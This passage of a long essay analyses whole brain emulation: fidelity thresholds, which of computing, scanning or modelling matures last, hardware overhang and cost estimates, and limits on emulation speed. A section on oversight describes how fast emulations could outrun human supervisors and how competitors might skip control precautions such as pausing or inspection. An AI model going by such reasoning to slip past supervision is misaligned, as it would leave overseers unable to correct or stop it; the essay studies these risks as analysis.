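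A team could nevertheless announce it as the first human brain emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues' minimum standard requires a model to cover at least 95 per cent of the neurons across 95 per cent of the brain's volume, follow an accurate wiring diagram, distinguish cell types and run at the speed at which neurons fire. It does not require learning. Schons's own list of necessary parts includes learning, hormones and some cells other than neurons, and no existing model has everything on that list. Such an announcement could give the world useful notice, because the harder problem would remain.

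The results with flies may understate that problem. Mineault points out that one fly's brain is wired much like another's and that this wiring drives much of what the fly does. In the cortex of a mammal, far more depends on learning. A method that succeeds with flies by counting synapses could therefore fail with mice.

### Why the economic change could still be sudden

A mouse emulation would help neuroscientists and perhaps drug companies, but it could not do office work. An impaired human emulation might earn little more. In a 2011 debate at the trading firm Jane Street, Yudkowsky said that getting 90 per cent of a human right does not produce 90 per cent of a scientist, just as dialling 90 per cent of his phone number correctly does not get you 90 per cent of him.

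A modest improvement in an emulation's accuracy could turn it from a useless worker into a good one. If a job has 50 steps that must all be right, and errors are independent, an emulation that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes the job about once in 200 attempts. At 99 per cent per step it succeeds 61 per cent of the time, and at 99.9 per cent it succeeds 95 per cent of the time.

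For most of his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson argued that innovation comes from many small steps, which leak between firms and keep any one team from getting far ahead. He made an exception for emulation, saying that an emulation is worthless until it works, and that it then works as well as a person and can be copied many times. Yudkowsky restated this as a "sharp threshold" in what the technology produces as its quality improves, even though laboratories all over the world might be developing it, and Hanson agreed. He compared emulation to a signal from aliens that sounds like noise until someone finds the code and can learn their technical secrets.

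Hanson's concession is significant because it went against his general view. But emulations could still take a long time to cross a sharp threshold in quality. If engineers took five years to raise the emulation in the example from 90 to 99 per cent per step, employers would see it improve throughout that time. If they could run thousands of tests a day and fix each fault as they found it, the same improvement might take a month. Nobody knows which is more realistic, because nobody has yet had a faulty human emulation to repair.

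Hanson also gave a reason to think that weak minds can be worth something. When Yudkowsky asked why nobody raises chimpanzees to be scientists, Hanson answered that most animals won't take orders, and that even laboratories have many jobs that need little intelligence. An impaired emulation that cooperated might do such a job. Issawiki's *Discontinuities in usefulness of whole brain emulation technology* asks whether the usual argument for gradual progress, that people make bad versions of a thing before good ones, applies here. Bad versions of emulation will almost certainly exist, but the economic transition will be gradual only if somebody wants to pay for them.

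Low-fidelity emulations, if somebody builds them, could be dangerous. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* notes that such a copy might manage some human tasks while being alien in other respects. According to *Superintelligence 27*, copying a person's values might take higher fidelity than making an economically useful agent. Firms could then profit from emulations that do their jobs well but have lost some of the original person's restraint. A gradual arrival would give people more warning, but they would also live with such minds for longer.

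### Copying a finished design

Katja Grace's *Discontinuous paths* gives a more general reason to expect a jump. Technology almost always improves fairly smoothly, but Grace thinks emulation may be an exception because its builders would be "stealing" a finished technology instead of designing one. Suppose an advanced civilisation kept its nanotechnology in a locked store nearby. People could improve their lock-picking tools for years without getting any nanotechnology, then get all of it on the day they opened the lock.

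In the discussion under *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, one reader only partly accepted the comparison. The reader argued that there are many intermediate possibilities between understanding a brain and copying it, such as using a little understanding to make an emulation cheaper to run. Grace answered that she would still expect a jump over much of that range, wherever most of the result comes from copying. She suggested that a better picture might be many locked boxes, which people open with some mixture of lock-picking and knowledge of nanotechnology. Opening them one at a time would make progress less abrupt.

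Another reader offered the Human Genome Project as a precedent. Its researchers spent most of their time improving their machines and sequenced the largest share of the genome in the final year. Anyone who judged progress by the share completed would have thought for years that little was happening. The example supports Grace's point about timing, although the early work was visible to people who tracked improvements in the machines.

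Grace found it odd that people also expect AI built from scratch to arrive with a jump, for entirely different reasons, and wondered whether this was a coincidence. If both technologies would arrive abruptly, emulation lacks one of the advantages its supporters claim for it. If only emulation would, it would be the more abrupt of the two, which is the opposite of what the usual comparison assumes.

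### Which technology comes last

How sudden the change would be depends partly on whether computing, scanning or modelling is the last to become good enough. In the 2011 debate, Hanson worried about emulation mainly if computing was already cheap when the first one worked, because its makers could then run a great many copies very quickly. He thought this relatively unlikely, because he expected computing to be the last of the three.

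Of the other two possibilities, Hanson found scanning coming last less threatening than modelling coming last. A large consortium would probably form to pay for the final scan once the price had fallen far enough, and outsiders could follow its progress. If modelling came last, the scans and computers would already exist, but nobody could easily predict when someone would work out how brain cells behave.

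| Last to mature | How much warning | What follows the first success |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Good, because hardware prices are public | A few slow or expensive emulations, then more as prices fall |
| Scanning | Fairly good, because the final scan is a large project | Possibly many copies at once, but only of the people in the first scans |
| Modelling | Poor, because the missing knowledge could come at any time | Possibly many copies at once, of anyone whose scan is already on file |

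The same distinction affects how much warning we would get from animal emulations. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain. If scanning is the obstacle and its price per neuron halves every two years, the price of a human scan would take about 20 years to fall to what the mouse scan cost. A government willing to pay 100 times the price of the mouse scan would still have to wait about seven years. In either case, people could learn from mouse emulations in the meantime.

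If modelling is the obstacle, most of that interval could disappear. Mouse and human neurons share much of their chemistry, so whatever prevented a human emulation from working would probably prevent a mouse emulation too. Once somebody solved the problem for mice, a working human emulation might follow soon, especially if the human scans were ready. The long sequence of emulations from worm to human therefore gives good warning if the difficulty is the size of the brain, but much less if it is missing knowledge.

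Missing knowledge currently looks like a bigger obstacle than computing power. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in China ran a simulation with 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, at 1/120 of natural speed. According to Schons, the team had to guess the wiring from a coarse MRI scan and gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth of its proper number of synapses. This crude human-scale model was running before anyone had mapped a whole mouse brain. An accurate model would need far more hardware, but Schons considers data the tighter limit.

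Many experts also expect software to take over most of the proofreading soon, which would remove the main expense in mapping brains. Recording living brains is much further behind. The best optical methods can record about a million mouse neurons 20 times a second, but a complete recording would need to cover all 70 million about 200 times a second. Schons therefore expects modellers of larger brains to rely increasingly on inferring activity from dead tissue, a method that remains speculative.

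This makes modelling the most likely of the three to come last, contrary to what Hanson expected in 2011, and so favours an abrupt arrival. The missing knowledge might still come in pieces. Researchers could find the rules for one type of synapse at a time, and their emulated mice would then learn some things and fail at others. Such mixed results would be a useful sign, though harder to interpret than a price.

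### What other AI developers could take from partial emulations

The steps before a human emulation would also produce knowledge that other AI developers could use, which is why Bostrom expects neuromorphic AI to come first. If it does, the human-level start that was expected to make the transition gradual may never happen.

Wiring diagrams can reveal how a circuit computes. Mineault's example is a physical ring of neurons in the fly's brain that works as a compass, where a spot of activity moves around the ring as the fly turns. The wiring behind the fly's compound eye resembles a convolutional network, a standard design for recognising images. But engineers had such networks long before they had the fly map, which shows a limit to the worry. Several of the hobbyists' projects trained so much ordinary machine learning on top of the fly's wiring that, in Mineault's view, the wiring was irrelevant.

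Update rules would probably be more useful to AI developers than wiring. A rule that explained how a mouse learns from a handful of examples might improve machines that need millions. One reader of *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* argued that a brain with a small neocortex, the outer layer that is large in humans, would be enough, because a human brain is just a larger version of it. If that is right, a company with a working mouse emulation could enlarge the emulation's cortex and reach human ability without scanning a human brain. The result would have no human memories and no particular reason to have human values. But it is a strong claim that size is the only important difference, and nobody has tested it.

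The objection is somewhat weaker if emulation works the way its supporters hope, because builders who copied a brain without understanding it would have few principles to pass on. But emulation would also arrive most abruptly in that case. Another reader in the same discussion described the case as poor neuroscience combined with imaging and computers good enough to run an emulation anyway, and thought it "really could lead to a huge jump". Better neuroscience would make the jump smaller, and the same reader concluded that it would also make emulation less likely to come first, because other AI would advance as people learned from the brain.

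It is unclear how much AI developers still need from the brain. Schons took up emulation mainly to make advanced AI safer, but has become less certain of that plan because AI built from scratch is developing so fast. The faster it develops, the less a learning rule from a mouse brain would add. If the rule proved valuable, a long interval between mouse and human emulations would give governments more time to prepare for emulated people, but it would also give companies more time to build something else from the same research.

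## What one emulation costs to run and how much hardware would be waiting

If knowledge of the brain is the last thing emulation needs, the computers will already exist when the first emulation works. How abruptly the world changed would then depend largely on how many emulations those computers could run. At human speed the number is

N = M ÷ C

where M is the computing power available and C is the amount one emulation needs. A hardware overhang exists when N is well above 1 on the first day.

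### Why a late arrival would be sharper

In *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (where "singularity" means an intelligence explosion), Shulman and Sandberg (2010) examined a forecast popular among AI researchers. The forecast was that cheap computers would exceed the brain's processing power within a few decades and human-level software would follow within another two decades, so human-level AI would arrive before 2060.

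The doubtful step in the argument is the assumption that more hardware leads to better software. In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg (2010) pointed out that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of computer scientists twentyfold, without an equally radical gain in machine intelligence. Better hardware had helped with chess and computer vision, but better software had often helped more. Software may depend on rare insights and on experiments that must be done one after another, so 10,000 researchers working for a year would probably not beat 1,000 working for ten years.

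If the software is ready before the hardware, the first human-level system will need about the largest computer its makers can afford. They will have no hardware left for a second copy, so the number of copies can grow only as fast as people build or buy more chips.

Now suppose that software is hard. Hardware keeps improving after it has passed the level a human-level system needs, and the surplus grows every year that the software is late. If affordable computing power doubles every d years and the software comes T years after the hardware was good enough, then

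N = 2^(T/d)

With a doubling time of two years, a ten-year delay allows 32 copies to run at once and a 20-year delay allows about a thousand. Sandberg concluded that an early singularity would at first grow only as fast as Moore's law, the steady improvement in computer chips, while a late one would be very sharp. He found it hard to argue coherently for a singularity that was both late and smooth.

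That conclusion assumes hardware keeps improving while the software doesn't. If chip progress stalled for 20 years, the late arrival of emulations could be as gentle as an early one. Sandberg briefly considered the idea of deliberately slowing Moore's law, but doubted that anyone would want to.

He saw a possible way out if AI built from scratch was going to arrive late and advance abruptly. People could work harder on scanning and neuroscience to achieve emulation first, while computers were still barely powerful enough for it. He even thought it might be relatively good if emulation research gave AI developers useful insights, which is usually seen as a danger, because AI would then arrive earlier and with less spare hardware. But he warned that researchers could get stuck on the neuroscience, in which case "hardware overhang applies to brain emulations too". That case is now the more likely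 one, since missing knowledge looks like a bigger obstacle than computing power.

### Miller's billion-dollar emulation

The economist James Miller described a version of the gentle case in a guest post for the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky. He argued that whoever made the first emulation would be famous forever, so rich people and firms would pay for one even at a large loss. He imagined a group with $300 million that rents off-peak time on other people's machines instead of buying a computer. If the group needs only a thousand hours to demonstrate the emulation, it can use roughly $3 billion worth of hardware. Even then, the emulation might take ten seconds to think what a person thinks in one.

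At that speed, ten hours of computing gives one hour of thought, which costs $3 million. A senior professional costs perhaps $200 an hour, so the price would have to fall 15,000-fold before employers took much interest. If the price of computing halved every two years, that would take about 28 years. If engineers could also run the emulation on a hundredth of the hardware, it would take about 14 years.

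Miller thought that people would start planning for cheap emulations long before they had any, and that this expectation would change the world. He worried that governments might spend trillions on crash programmes, and that the American and Chinese militaries might each take large risks with safety for fear that the other would win. In his scenario, an expensive first emulation leaves time before cheap ones arrive, but governments may spend much of it racing each other.

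### From synapses to chips

Whether Miller's expensive stage would happen depends on what an emulation needs to run. The most detailed public estimate comes from the 2026 memo whose author doubted that emulation would matter for the AI transition. Its figures are rough. The author worked them out with a lot of help from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which wrote most of the appendices containing the calculations.

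The memo starts from one of the brain models that Zanichelli and colleagues costed. This model divides each neuron into five electrical compartments and lets each synapse strengthen or weaken briefly after a burst of signals. It recalculates everything 10,000 times per second of brain activity. In floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), the usual measure of arithmetic speed, the cost is:

- neurons: 8.6 × 10^10 neurons × 3.45 × 10^6 FLOP/s each ≈ 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s
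- synapses: 1.7 × 10^14 synapses × 8 × 10^4 FLOP/s each ≈ 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s

The total is about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, and synapses account for 98 per cent of it. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, does most of its work in circuits that multiply large grids of numbers. Brain models are too irregular to use those circuits, and the rest of the chip performs about 6.7 × 10^13 FLOP/s. The arithmetic alone would therefore need around 209,000 chips.

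Moving the data is harder than doing the arithmetic. If each synapse takes up 16 bytes and the program reads all of them 10,000 times a second, the chips must fetch about 27 million terabytes per second. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, all the AI chips shipped since 2022 can move about 70 million terabytes per second. Two emulations would use most of that capacity if the chips reused no data internally. With some reuse, the memo's estimate is 400,000 to a million chips for one emulation.

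Updating each synapse only when a signal arrives would take far less computation. Most neurons fire only a few times a second, so almost all of those synapse updates happen when no signal has arrived. Between signals, the state of a synapse fades along a known curve, so the program can calculate its current state in one step when the next signal arrives. At one signal per second, that takes about 100 operations per synapse instead of 80,000. The reduction for the whole brain is smaller, between tenfold and fiftyfold, because the neurons still need constant updating and the chips have to send signals to one another.

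Adding long-term learning, which the original model left out, roughly doubles both the arithmetic and the memory. Storing numbers less precisely partly offsets both increases. After all these adjustments, fewer than 10,000 chips could probably handle the arithmetic, but the memory still has to hold the state of every synapse, including the idle ones. That takes about 3.5 petabytes, or 3.5 million gigabytes. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so the emulation needs roughly 40,000 of them.

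Memory is therefore the limit. Zanichelli and colleagues also name memory capacity and the speed of connections between chips as the main bottlenecks, and estimate that a human-scale model needs 1 to 3 petabytes. The memo gets below 40,000 chips by assuming that engineers could delete the weakest half or more of the synapses without changing how the emulation behaves, which gives a central estimate of 20,000 chips and an optimistic one of 10,000. Nobody has tested such deletion on a detailed brain model, so it may not work, and even the central estimate depends on it.

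The estimate could also be too low because thousands of chips would lose time passing signals to one another, and nobody knows how much. Published tests of the signal-by-signal method cover only networks that fit on a single chip. The Fudan team's crude human-scale simulation used only somewhat more processors than the memo's optimistic figure, and it ran far slower than a brain.

### The hourly bill

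At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million for a year of continuous use. If the emulation runs at human speed, it costs 200 times as much as the $200-an-hour professional. Even at five times human speed, which is close to the limit for this hardware according to the memo, each hour of thought would cost $8,000.

At these prices, the $300 million from Miller's sponsor would rent 150,000 chips for a thousand hours, enough for seven emulations at human speed instead of one at a tenth of that speed. If somebody produced a good scan and working software tomorrow, hardware would not delay them for long. The slow and ruinously expensive stage might still occur if the first team used the wasteful method, since $300 million would then run one emulation for only a few hundred hours. People already have enough money for a first demonstration but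 don't yet know how to do it. Each year that this remains true shortens the warning Miller expected people to get.

### How many the world could run

The memo takes its forecast of the world's AI hardware from *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, which put the stock at 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026 and 100 million by the end of 2027. At 20,000 each, the 2027 stock would run

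100,000,000 ÷ 20,000 = 5,000 emulations

or 50 if emulation got 1 per cent of the hardware.

Recent growth has been fast enough for that. From the scenario's figure of 18 million at the end of 2025, the stock would have to grow 2.2-fold in 2026 and 2.5-fold in 2027. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, and its *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year.

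| Estimate | Chips per emulation | Cost per hour | World total, 40 million chips | World total, 100 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 40,000 | $80,000 | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Central | 20,000 | $40,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Optimistic | 10,000 | $20,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |

Counting chips in H100-equivalents introduces some error. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* bases the unit on how many simple 8-bit operations a chip can do per second, but an emulation mainly needs memory. The H200, for example, has 76 per cent more memory than the H100 but counts as about the same amount of computing, so holding the same brain would take only a little more than half as many H200s. Epoch's figures also include chips that buyers have received but not yet switched on, and most of its estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, which is small compared with the uncertainty about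 the emulation itself.

A few thousand emulations would be far fewer than some people have imagined. In 2008 Shulman argued that a government could give a successful project a large part of the nation's server farms, letting it run "many millions of copies" at once. He assumed that an emulation already cost less than a highly paid human. At the memo's prices, software would have to become 200 times more efficient to bring an emulation down to $200 an hour. Each emulation would then need 100 chips, so 40 million chips would run 400,000 emulations. Running the millions Shulman described would take several more years of growth in the number of chips, or much more efficient software.

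### Whose hardware it is

Companies already use all of this hardware to train and run language models, and according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), demand for the models' output appears to be growing much faster than the supply of chips. By the memo's estimate, the 20,000 chips behind one emulation could instead serve 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. A firm that wanted only cheap intellectual work would have little reason to switch to emulations.

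A government, or a company with a special reason to value emulations, could still move quickly, because a few organisations control most of the chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI had the use of about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at that time, enough to run 85 emulations on the central estimate. One emulation would also fit in a single building, which matters because its chips must exchange signals constantly. The largest AI data centre already had 300,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025, and the computing power of the largest has been doubling every seven months.

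In 2010 Shulman and Sandberg pictured a project that stretched its budget to run a single mind. A team that could afford to rent 20,000 chips would still be in roughly that position. But companies have since built a stock of suitable hardware for language models that is more than a thousand times larger than the team's share. The overhang is therefore large only for someone who could commandeer the rest of that stock.

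### If the brain's useful work is much cheaper

The figures so far are for a model that reproduces individual synapses. In 2020 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated how much computing power would be enough to do the brain's useful work by any method. His central estimate was about 10^15 FLOP/s, which is 14,000 times less than the synapse-level model needs before the memo's reductions and several hundred times less than it needs after them.

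Reaching 10^15 FLOP/s takes about 15 H100 chips at their ordinary speed, so a stock of 40 million chips would run about 2.7 million human-level minds instead of 2,000. If the program could use the circuits designed for AI, one chip might be enough for each mind, and the total would be closer to 40 million minds.

Carlsmith's estimate applies to the program that does the job with the least computation, and nobody has that program for the brain. An emulation would approach his figure only as engineers learned which details they could safely drop. Until then, AI built from scratch could have a far larger overhang than emulation on the same chips. This supports Bostrom's suggestion that inefficiency might slow an emulation takeoff.

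### Sandberg's simulated futures

In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) later generated 100,000 random futures to estimate the probabilities of the different orders in which the required technologies could arrive. For each future, the program picked a level of detail for the emulation, a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, a path for the price of computing that eventually levelled off, and dates on which scanning and neuroscience became good enough. The first emulation arrived once scanning, neuroscience and affordable computing were all ready. Among the futures that produced an emulation, the median arrival date was 2064.

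Hardware came last in 56 per cent of cases, neuroscience in 35 per cent and scanning in 8 per cent. Sandberg also calculated the "overshoot" for each future, which is the number of emulations that a million dollars' worth of computing could run when emulation arrived. He chose a million dollars as roughly the price at which emulations start to compete with human workers.

When hardware came last, the overshoot was between 0.001 and 1 by definition, since the budget had only just become sufficient. The lowest values came from projects that needed the full billion dollars. When scanning or neuroscience came last, the most common overshoots were mostly below 1,000, but the top quarter reached several billion. The extreme cases combined a late breakthrough with a brain that was unexpectedly simple to run, and Sandberg did not know how seriously to take them.

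He was similarly cautious about the exercise, which mostly combined his own guesses. When he replaced the data on computer prices with an older set, neuroscience was the last obstacle to be overcome in 51 per cent of cases and hardware in only 32 per cent. The probabilities are too sensitive to the choice of data to settle which obstacle will be last.

In Sandberg's futures, emulation tended to arrive earlier when neuroscience or scanning was the last piece to be ready than when hardware was. This result also complicates the idea that an early transition would be soft. Emulation came earlier in those cases partly because he assumed that serious research would begin within 30 years. But an early arrival can also mean that the brain needed less computing power than people expected, which leaves more hardware to spare. The overhang depends on how long the knowledge lags behind the hardware,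 and the calendar date is a poor guide to that lag.

The lag could become very large if the first human emulation arrives in the late 2040s, Schons's optimistic date. Suppose the world has 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, the stock then doubles only every two years, far more slowly than now, and the price of computing halves at the same pace. By the end of 2048 the stock would have doubled 11 times. Even with no improvement in software, the world could then run about four million emulations of the kind the memo describes, at roughly $20 an hour each. Emulations would be cheaper to employ than skilled professionals from the start, so there would be none of the expensive years in which Miller expected everyone to prepare.

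## Running emulations faster than biological brains

Whoever owned the spare hardware could also try to run one emulation faster instead of running more of them. The extra speed might remove the protection that a human-level start offers. A copy of an ordinary engineer would be no cleverer than the original, but at a thousand times human speed it would live through a forty-year career in about two weeks. Nobody would have to understand or improve its mind first. If speed is that easy to raise, the first emulation could become a speed superintelligence as soon as someone moved it to faster machines.

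Bostrom gives the best-known illustrations in a passage of *Superintelligence* that *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes. At 10,000 times human speed, an emulation could get through a book in seconds and finish a doctoral thesis between lunch and dinner. At a million times, one working day would hold about a thousand years of intellectual work. The outside world would seem almost still. If a friend dropped a teacup, an emulation at 10,000 times human speed would watch it fall for several hours, by Bostrom's account. (For a drop of one metre, 75 minutes is closer.)

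Estimates of how fast emulations could run come from comparing electronics with neurons. According to *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom estimates that digital components are about ten million times faster than neurons and can communicate about two million times faster.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects emulations in an emulation economy to typically run at a thousand times human speed, with managers and programmers among the fast workers. He assumes specialised and highly parallel hardware, and thinks the cost of running an emulation would then be roughly proportional to its speed, probably up to at least a million times human speed. Two emulations running at the typical speed could meet in virtual reality without noticeable delay only if their hardware were within 15 kilometres of each other.

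### Oversight by people at ordinary speed

People who supervise a fast emulation need time to notice a problem, discuss it and act, and the emulation keeps thinking in the meantime.

| What the supervisors do | Time for an emulation at 5 times human speed | Time at 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| Take ten minutes to answer a message | 50 minutes | about a week |
| Sleep for eight hours | 40 hours | about 11 months |
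| Go home from Friday evening to Monday morning | about 13 days | about 7 years |
| Take a month to reach a decision | 5 months | 83 years |

At five times human speed, an emulation does a full week's work while its supervisors sleep. A company with night shifts could cope with this. At a thousand times human speed, about a thousand people would have to read without a break to keep up with everything one emulation wrote. Supervisors would have to sample its work or rely on software, and they would learn of most of its decisions long after it made them.

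Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asks at what point events would outrun governments, which react in weeks or months, and then individuals, who react in seconds or minutes. *Superintelligence 5* observes that organisations are slower than their own members. A shop assistant can try to stop a thief at once, but the shop's managers took months beforehand to work out what the assistant should do. Supervisors of a fast emulation would likewise have to decide in advance what it may do and when to stop it.

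People supervising an emulation would have a strong advantage if they controlled the computer, because they would also control the emulation's speed. They could pause it every night, or run it fast only while it was disconnected from the outside world. They could also use fast emulations as inspectors, although somebody would then have to trust the inspectors. But each precaution reduces the work gained from running emulations fast, so a competitor who skipped it would gain an advantage. Hanson adds that leaders could run faster than the people they lead, which would make strong central rule more feasible. Fast rulers might supervise other emulations well, but ordinary governments would have difficulty supervising the rulers.

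### The time available for each step

Whether emulations could reach such speeds depends on how quickly many chips can work together. Detailed brain models advance in steps of 0.1 milliseconds of brain time. In each step, the chips calculate the new state of every neuron, collect the signals from those that have just fired, send the signals to the chips that need them, and add their effects to the receiving neurons. A signal can affect a nearby neuron in the next step. If all the chips synchronise after every step, each step lasts until the slowest chip has finished.

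At s times human speed, the chips have to finish each step in

100 ÷ s microseconds

The 2026 memo that put one emulation at about 20,000 chips also contains an estimate of how long the computation would take:

- each chip holds 86 billion ÷ 20,000 = 4.3 million neurons
- each neuron needs about 345 operations per step, or 1.5 × 10^9 for the whole chip
- at 1.3 × 10^14 operations per second, the chip's peak speed with less precise numbers, this takes about 11 microseconds

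| Speed | Time for each step | Time left after 11 microseconds of computation |
|---|---|---|
| human | 100 microseconds | 89 microseconds |
| 5 times human | 20 microseconds | 9 microseconds |
| 10 times human | 10 microseconds | none |
| 100 times human | 1 microsecond | none |
| 1,000 times human | 0.1 microseconds | none |

At five times human speed, the chips would have 9 microseconds to exchange signals and update the synapses, which is feasible according to the memo. At ten times, they would run out of time before sending anything. Even with instant communication, this machine could not run faster than about nine times human speed.

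Up to that limit, extra speed would cost little. The emulation needs 20,000 chips for their memory, so at human speed much of their arithmetic capacity would be idle. The owner could run the emulation five times faster without renting more chips, and would have strong reason to do so. Even the first emulations would therefore probably run faster than a human brain.

Increasing the number of chips to 40,000 would halve the number of neurons each one has to update, but it would not make messages travel faster. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025), a review of attempts to speed up a standard brain simulation, gives a delay of 5 microseconds for an older network connection and 0.5 for a modern one. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports a delay of 1.07 microseconds for a single hop on LineShine, a new Chinese supercomputer. At 100 times human speed,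 a whole step would be over before a message made that hop.

The brain's delays make this limit less strict than it looks. Signals take longer to reach distant neurons, and in Feng and colleagues' human-scale model, the average delay between sending a message and needing it was about 76 steps. Their software uses this delay to send signals while the processors are still calculating. If engineers kept closely connected neurons on the same chip, only a few signals would have to cross the network within one step.

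Bostrom's two-millionfold advantage in signalling holds for a machine the size of a brain. In a machine 100 metres across, roughly 700 times wider, signals would have farther to travel, which would cut the advantage to about 3,000 even if switches and chips added no delay. An emulation that fills a building therefore could not run at a million times human speed.

### How fast simulations run today

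The largest simulations are still far slower than a brain. The Fudan University team's human-scale simulation, which used simplified neurons, is usually said to run at 1/120 of real speed, but that is the slowest of the three results in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022). Simulating one second of brain activity took 119 seconds when the neurons fired 30 times a second on average, 79 seconds at 15 times a second and 65 seconds at 7 times a second. Real neurons mostly fire less often than that, so 1/65 is a fairer figure.

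Even so, the comparison makes the technology look better than it is. The Fudan model advanced in steps of one millisecond of simulated time, ten times longer than those of a detailed model, and left out learning and the delays between neurons. Each step took about 65 milliseconds to compute. A detailed emulation running at five times human speed would have to compute a much more complicated step in 20 microseconds, more than 3,000 times faster.

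More detailed neurons slow a simulation further. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* (November 2025) describes a model of the whole mouse cortex with almost ten million neurons, whose branches are each divided into many compartments. On Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers, the model took about 32 seconds to simulate each second of activity, according to *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025). Anton Arkhipov, who worked on the project, told GeekWire that running such a model does not mean it is "complete or accurate".

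Small simulations are much faster. The standard test is a model of the cortex beneath one square millimetre of brain surface, with 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. In 2018 the best computers ran it at little more than half of real time. By 2023 a system of 35 linked reprogrammable boards ran it 20 times faster than real time. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) reports the current record of 22.7 times, reached with four commercial AI chips. Each core on these chips has its own fast memory, so it rarely waits for data.

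When Schöfmann and colleagues doubled the number of chips to eight, the speed fell to 15.6 times at best. But adding machines helped Feng and colleagues, who simulated a much larger model with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. Quadrupling the number of machines made their simulation run about 3.8 times as fast. When the same supercomputer simulated only half a brain, adding the last machines helped less, because each machine's calculations were too short to cover the time spent on messages.

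These results are consistent. More hardware makes a simulation faster as long as each chip has plenty of computation to do, but stops helping once the chips are communicating most of the time. Hanson's rule that cost is proportional to speed may hold for slow emulations and fail for fast ones, at least on today's hardware. An owner who had reached the limit would have to spend any further money on more copies instead of more speed.

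### What could raise the limit

Specialised chips are the most obvious way to go faster. Neuroscientists want to simulate learning over hours or days, so they are already trying to run the one-millimetre model at 100 times real speed. Senk and colleagues think specialised digital hardware could plausibly do this if its transistors shrink to sizes that other chips already use. But the model is about a millionth of a brain, and a human emulation would have to synchronise far more chips.

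BrainScaleS, a system from Heidelberg University, gives up some flexibility to run 10,000 times faster than biology. Each simulated neuron has its own analogue circuit, whose voltage behaves like a real neuron's without the system calculating it step by step. But so far only a reduced version of the one-millimetre model fits on it. A next-generation chip holds 131,072 synapses, according to Schöfmann and colleagues, so a human brain's 170 trillion would take about 1.3 billion chips. The circuits also limit how many connections a neuron can have, so a faithful emulation might not fit on any number of chips.

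Simplifying the model would help with any hardware. Time steps of one millisecond would give the chips ten times as long to compute each step, and neurons with fewer compartments would need less arithmetic. In Lu and colleagues' model, using longer steps changed the neurons' voltages by around 5 per cent over one second of activity, compared with a run using extremely short steps, and the errors tended to grow with time. Such errors may be harmless if they are no larger than the brain's natural noise, but nobody can check this on a human emulation yet.

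Some shortcuts in current simulations won't carry over to emulations. Feng and colleagues saved computer memory by discarding synapses and recreating them from a random-number generator whenever a signal arrives. This works because the synapses in their model start with random strengths and never change. An emulation has to store every synapse, since a person's memories depend on the differences between synapses.

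A limit of five times human speed would preserve much of the safety margin. If, as before, emulated researchers need 20 subjective years to upgrade their own minds, the work would take four calendar years at five times human speed, compared with about a week at a thousand times. But the limit applies to a very detailed model running on AI chips from 2023 and 2024. If the first human emulation arrives in the late 2040s, engineers will have had two more decades to design hardware, and leaner software could fit an emulation onto so few chips that messages would travel only very short distances. The fivefold limit is therefore a reasonable estimate for an emulation built today, but a weak basis for planning several decades ahead.

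### How much faster research would go

A researcher who thinks a thousand times faster does not necessarily make discoveries a thousand times faster, because some of the work consists of waiting for equipment, materials and other people. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, gives the overall gain. If thinking takes up a share p of a project's time and becomes s times faster, while everything else takes as long as before, then

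overall speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

| Share of time spent thinking | Speedup if thinking is 5 times faster | 100 times faster | 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 4.8 | 50 | 91 |
| 100% | 5 | 100 | 1,000 |

If experiments take half of the research time, faster thinking can at most double the speed of research, and an emulation running at five times human speed achieves most of that gain. If thinking takes 90 per cent of the time, the limit is tenfold. Engineering limits on emulation speed therefore matter much less for laboratory science than for work that is almost entirely thought.

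Yudkowsky argues that speed is very valuable. He says a long series of discoveries separates the present from the eleventh century, and people had to make them one after another. Nobody could have invented the transistor before someone discovered electricity, for example. He thinks an extra decade helps science much more than extra scientists do, and points out that Intel did not simply double its research staff to bring out chips twice as fast. An emulation running ten times faster than a biological brain would do a decade of work in a year.

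Yudkowsky's evidence that thinking is usually the bottleneck is that most laboratories shut at night. If instruments were the bottleneck, laboratories would keep them running while researchers slept. Astronomers and particle physicists do schedule every minute on their telescopes and accelerators, and he expects that doubling astronomers' speed would only make them twice as frustrated. Theoretical mathematics, at the other extreme, needs almost no equipment.

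This is good evidence that somewhat faster researchers would speed up most laboratories, but it is little evidence about the effect of a thousandfold increase. Suppose a laboratory keeps its instruments busy for eight hours a day. If its researchers thought faster and never went home, the instruments could do at most three times as much work, because they would then be running around the clock. After that, instrument time would limit the laboratory, as it does an observatory.

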